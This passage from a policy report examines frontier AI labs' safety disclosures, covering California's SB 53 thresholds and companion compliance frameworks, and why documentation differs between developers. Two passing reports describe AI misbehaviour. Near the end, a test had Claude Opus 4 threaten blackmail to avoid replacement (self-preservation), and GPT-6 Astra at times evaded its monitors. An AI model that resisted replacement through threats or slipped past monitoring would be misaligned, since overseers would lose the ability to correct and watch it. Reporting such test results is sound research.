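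The threshold also makes violations hard to prove. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders often overestimate it, they may accuse a company of omitting a report that was not required. A company could also excuse a missing report by claiming that its model fell below the threshold, and outsiders could not easily check.

One possible fix is to lower the compute threshold, perhaps to the EU's 10^25 operations. This would be easy to write into law, but it would cover more models that pose little risk, and the threshold would need lowering again later. The law could instead cover models that reach a certain level in tests, which is closer to what people worry about. But a developer wouldn't know before training whether the law applied, and it might have a reason to test less thoroughly. A simpler option would be to cover every flagship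 model from a large frontier developer, regardless of training compute. That would have included all of Anthropic's leading models in 2026, but it would miss a strong model from a small company.

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. An earlier version of the bill gave the attorney general power to make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

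### What the laws have changed

Disclosure laws have had their clearest effect so far on frameworks. Before 2026, a company that dropped a promise from its framework faced only criticism. In California, a large developer now risks a penalty if it breaks its framework or materially changes it without publishing a justification. If regulators enforce this rule, companies should make fewer of the undisclosed changes that Zhu found.

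But companies have responded by writing separate documents for the law. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and named the newer Frontier Governance Framework as the one that satisfies SB 53. Similarly, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its older scaling policy. Separate documents make sense for a company that wants to experiment with stricter rules without risking a fine each time it changes them. They could also mean that the company's more ambitious promises aren't legally binding.

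OpenAI's newer framework avoids firm commitments in some places. For example, the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, and most of its tiers for loss of control could change substantially. If the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex happened again, OpenAI could argue that a breach of the Preparedness Framework was not a breach of the law. It is uncertain how a court would treat that argument, partly because the newer framework describes the two as working together.

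There is less evidence that the laws have led developers to publish new documents at release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were all publishing some dangerous-capability results in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. Developers can comply by publishing a system card, so those that already wrote good ones had little to add. Meta improved the most, between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. The new law may have contributed, but the timing is weak evidence of that because Meta had also rebuilt its AI operation and changed how it released its best models.

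Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon is a more specific sign of legal influence. It covers the four risks that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its title also resembles the Code's name for a model report, and Google published it about two months after the Commission's enforcement powers began. Google's own framework already covered much of this material, so the law probably influenced the report's form and length more than which tests Google ran.

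The laws may also have led developers to publish safety documents sooner. SpaceXAI published test results for Grok 4.5 much sooner after launch than it had for Grok 4. But one late card doesn't prove compliance, and the company had already published cards before SB 53 took effect. A fair test would compare several dozen releases before and after January 2026, using the same definition of a document and the same deadline. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

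Policy experts who have studied the American laws generally see them as a beginning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues likewise describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. They argue that the state also needs the means to verify what companies report, which is the part California has developed least. Illinois's audits could provide some of that verification from 2028, since auditors will be able to see what companies have redacted.

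The developers with the largest gaps, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, are mostly outside the reach of these American laws or can plausibly claim to be. Mistral will be a test of the EU's approach because it is based in France and signed the Code. It could give the AI Office a full model report and still publish very little, in which case the law would have informed regulators but not the public.

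## Why disclosure differs between developers

SpaceXAI and Anthropic are both American companies subject to California's law, yet they document their models very differently, so differences in law can't fully explain why disclosure varies. Because companies rarely say why a document is missing, most explanations rely on staff remarks, general company statements and comparisons between developers. These comparisons are rough because there are only about a dozen large developers and they differ in many ways at once.

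### Speed and testing time

There is good evidence that competition has shortened safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given evaluators only days to test its models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testing took six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some researchers at the company say it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

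Later accounts also describe pressure to move quickly. A New York Times story in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that a safety employee who had recently resigned also blamed a fast-paced culture. At xAI, Elon Musk told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). xAI published its Grok 4.5 card six days late in July 2026, which is consistent with pressure to move quickly.

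The claim that speed leads to missing documents, as opposed to weaker tests, is mostly inference, and OpenAI's record is the best counterexample. OpenAI reportedly tested o3 in days, yet Wan and colleagues credited it with publishing risk evaluations for o3 at release. In 2026 it replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days and still had a system card ready on launch day. A company in a hurry can evidently write up its tests on time, though it may have less testing to report.

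### Money and staff

Safety tests cost money, but a large developer can easily afford a single benchmark. One accidental run on GPT-5.2 Pro cost $6,000. Human uplift trials and expert reviews cost far more, so a small company might reasonably skip them.

Wan and colleagues divided the 13 companies in their index into six established firms and seven startups. The established firms averaged 46.4 points overall and the startups 35.6, which gives some support to the idea that smaller companies disclose less. But on the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, the startups were slightly ahead, by 3.9 points to 3.0. "Startup" is also a loose label, since it includes OpenAI. AI21 Labs is a better test because it is tiny compared with Google and Meta. It published risk evaluations at release, while Google and Meta did not.

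The size of safety teams is harder to compare because only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer had disclosed an organisation chart for the teams behind their flagship models. The clearest known change is at xAI, where Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that another cofounder and at least six other researchers had also left within a few weeks. Five months later, the company's card for Grok 4.5 covered more risks than its card for Grok 4.1, but it was late and contained errors, as one might expect from an understaffed team. The effect of staffing on disclosure is therefore also an inference, and the evidence for it is fairly weak.

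### Legal exposure

Anything a company writes about a danger can later be evidence that it knew. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* explains that a plaintiff in Hawaii wants a court to make OpenAI follow its published safety framework and restore an old pledge to spend 20% of its resources on safety research.

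Companies publish roughly what a cautious lawyer would recommend. All 13 companies in the Stanford index disclosed their terms of use, which can help them in court, but most published capability scores at launch without risk evaluations. This is the best comparison in favour of the legal explanation because it looks at different disclosures by the same companies at the same time. However, companies could also publish capability scores because they help sell the models.

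OpenAI's behaviour is evidence against the idea that developers withhold safety documentation because they fear lawsuits. OpenAI has faced these suits, one from California and another from the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, yet it published a detailed card for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. If that fear were decisive, OpenAI should have stopped publishing such details before almost any other developer. Withholding them also carries legal risk, because a company that tells customers about a danger is harder to accuse of hiding it. Florida is suing under a law against deceptive practices and accuses OpenAI of knowing that ChatGPT was dangerous.

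Some experts think liability deters disclosure. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested legal protection for developers that disclose a risk before they have a fix. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a weaker option, in which a developer confirms that an independent review took place but keeps the findings private. Keeping the findings private would reduce the developer's legal and reputational risk, but it would also remove public pressure to fix what the reviewers found. Developers have been sued, but the effect of those lawsuits on what companies publish is still an inference.

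### Trade secrets and hazardous details

Companies most often cite secrecy as their reason for not disclosing information. In the material for the 2025 Stanford index, Anthropic said for 27 of the 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that figures for training compute, combined with details of a model's architecture and data, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer the model. Companies also had questions about how to protect trade secrets under SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025).

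These reasons are plausible for training methods. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believed had used the most. But the reasons are much less convincing for safety results. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights and describe the architecture, which helps competitors far more than a test score would, but they publish no results from dangerous-capability evaluations.

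Hazardous details justify withholding test questions or a working jailbreak, but rarely the overall result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish results on biological risk without publishing instructions for a weapon. Developers may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that they may be reluctant to share stress tests that show their safeguards are weak. Bengio and colleagues point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that secrecy about training data can hide the use of copyrighted material. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment.

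#### When a warning helps a rival

A warning could also reveal that a company is ahead, even if it contains no technical details. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, turns this idea into a mathematical model. A lab finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders prepare, but a rival may speed up its own research to catch up. The lab publishes if

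benefit > cost of reporting + (chance that the rival speeds up because of the warning × loss if it does).

A lab that is ahead has more to lose by issuing a warning, so it withholds more of them. Its rival knows this and treats a warning as weaker evidence of a lead than it otherwise would.

Suppose that in Ding's model the benefit of publishing is 2 and reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. If a rival speeds up, an advanced lab loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. Of the labs that find a danger, 60% are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the lab is advanced. The table shows the results, and how they change if a subsidy raises the benefit to 2.8.

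| Invented example | Benefit of 2 | Benefit of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that publish | 20% | 28% |
| Less advanced labs that publish | 30% | 42% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 50% | 70% |

The subsidy produces more warnings, but each one is more likely to intensify the race. Ding finds that a confidential reporting channel can reduce this effect. If a lab warns only to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings lower the overall risk despite the faster race.

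This is theory, and Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed the warning as "fear-based marketing", which suggests that publicizing a danger can also attract customers. The theory also predicts differences between companies poorly, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the most advanced developers and publish the most about severe risks. It may better predict which individual findings they hold back.

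### Doubt that the risks are real

A company that doesn't believe in a risk has little reason to test for it. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former xAI employee said that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". By contrast, Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at Anthropic, told Fortune that sharing the company's safety standards was meant to start a "race to the top". The two companies' documents mostly differ as these attitudes would suggest.

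General disbelief in AI risk is an unlikely explanation for xAI's record, because its founder, Elon Musk, signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The difference in disclosure between xAI and Anthropic depends on how it is measured. *AI Transparency Atlas* used AI models to score the completeness of developers' documentation and gave both companies about 80%.

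Concern about catastrophe isn't necessary for good disclosure either. IBM earned nine of the ten Stanford points for risks and safeguards, and the risk scores it reported were for ordinary harms such as violent content, discrimination and leaks of personal data. The former employee's account is direct evidence about attitudes at xAI, though the source is anonymous. It is a guess that these attitudes caused a particular card to be late or missing.

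Wan and colleagues conclude that "organizational choice" is a core factor, because companies facing similar pressures disclose very different amounts. That seems right, but it leaves open why the companies chose differently.

### Who the documents are for

Developers may publish what their main audience asks for. The table groups the Stanford scores by type of customer. Wan and colleagues classed a company as serving both types if it had a mobile app and sold direct access to its model.

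| Main customers | Companies | Average total (of 100) | Average for risks and safeguards (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Writer | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| Both | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI | 30.3 | 2.9 |
| Consumers | Meta, Midjourney | 22.5 | 0.5 |

A firm that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risk, so it has a reason to ask about testing before it buys. IBM appeals to this concern by advertising "enterprise-grade trust". IBM accounts for only part of the business-focused developers' lead, since the other three still average five points for risks and safeguards.

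The pattern has important exceptions. Amazon's total of 39 is below Anthropic's and Google's, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher on risks and safeguards than every business-focused company except IBM. The pattern is evidence, but it doesn't show what buyers asked for, so the explanation for it is an inference.

The open-source community seems to want technical details, because engineers who run a model themselves need to know its size and architecture. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned 75% of the points for this kind of information, while OpenAI, Google and Amazon earned none. On risks and safeguards, the first three companies earned zero to two points and the others earned three to seven. Developers can serve both audiences, however. AI21 Labs did well on both measures, and OpenAI published dangerous-capability results for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

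Chinese developers may write safety documents mainly for their regulator. That would explain well why they keep their tests of political content private. It explains less about their disclosure of severe risks, which their filings to the regulator barely cover. It also can't explain why Moonshot published a hacking score for Kimi K3.1 Pro while DeepSeek, under the same regulator, published no safety results for V4.

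### What rewards or punishes disclosure

In economic theory, almost every seller discloses its quality if disclosure is free and buyers can verify it. The best seller discloses first. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, which pushes the next best seller to disclose too, and this continues until only the worst are silent. In practice, sellers often publish flattering facts and hide the rest.

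*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how buyers respond to information about AI quality. Participants did three kinds of task over ten rounds and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, some saw accuracy scores, and one group also saw how good the training data was. Accuracy scores helped people avoid poor systems but didn't make them use AI more often. Even with full information, people handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with always using one.

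Disclosure in this experiment therefore moved customers toward better products without enlarging the market. A developer with bad results would lose customers to those with good results, so it has a reason not to disclose. The experiment was about accuracy, and buyers probably put less pressure on developers over catastrophic risks, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

#### Press attention and criticism

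Publishing safety results can bring a developer worse publicity than withholding them. In May 2025 Anthropic published a 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, which included a test with a fictional scenario in which the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Headlines focused on the blackmail, and some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) thought the backlash would probably make other companies less forthcoming.

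There is little sign that this happened among the leading developers. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 a year later was more than twice as long, and OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors. Withholding documents also drew criticism, as when journalists faulted Google and xAI for missing ones. But outsiders can't see what companies decided to leave out. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, though it still said more on the subject than its competitors.

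Employees may also be penalized for speaking out about safety. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), three former OpenAI employees say the company fired them for doing so, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. If the three are right, their colleagues would have good reason not to challenge a misleading card. The dispute is unresolved, so this is weak evidence that speaking out is penalized.

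#### Investors and regulators

The evidence on investors is the weakest. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then called for a stronger version in August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this call could help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it supports safe development, and could also hinder competitors. That is one person's interpretation, and it doesn't show that investors pay more for a company with better safety documents. Capability scores are more clearly useful to investors, because they help them judge whether a product will sell.

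*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that informed SB 53, argues that public, verified risk assessments strengthen the incentive to follow good practice because companies that depart from it stand out. This effect depends on competitors publishing comparable results. If only some companies publish, a developer with alarming results may still prefer to withhold them and face a few days of complaints about the missing documentation.
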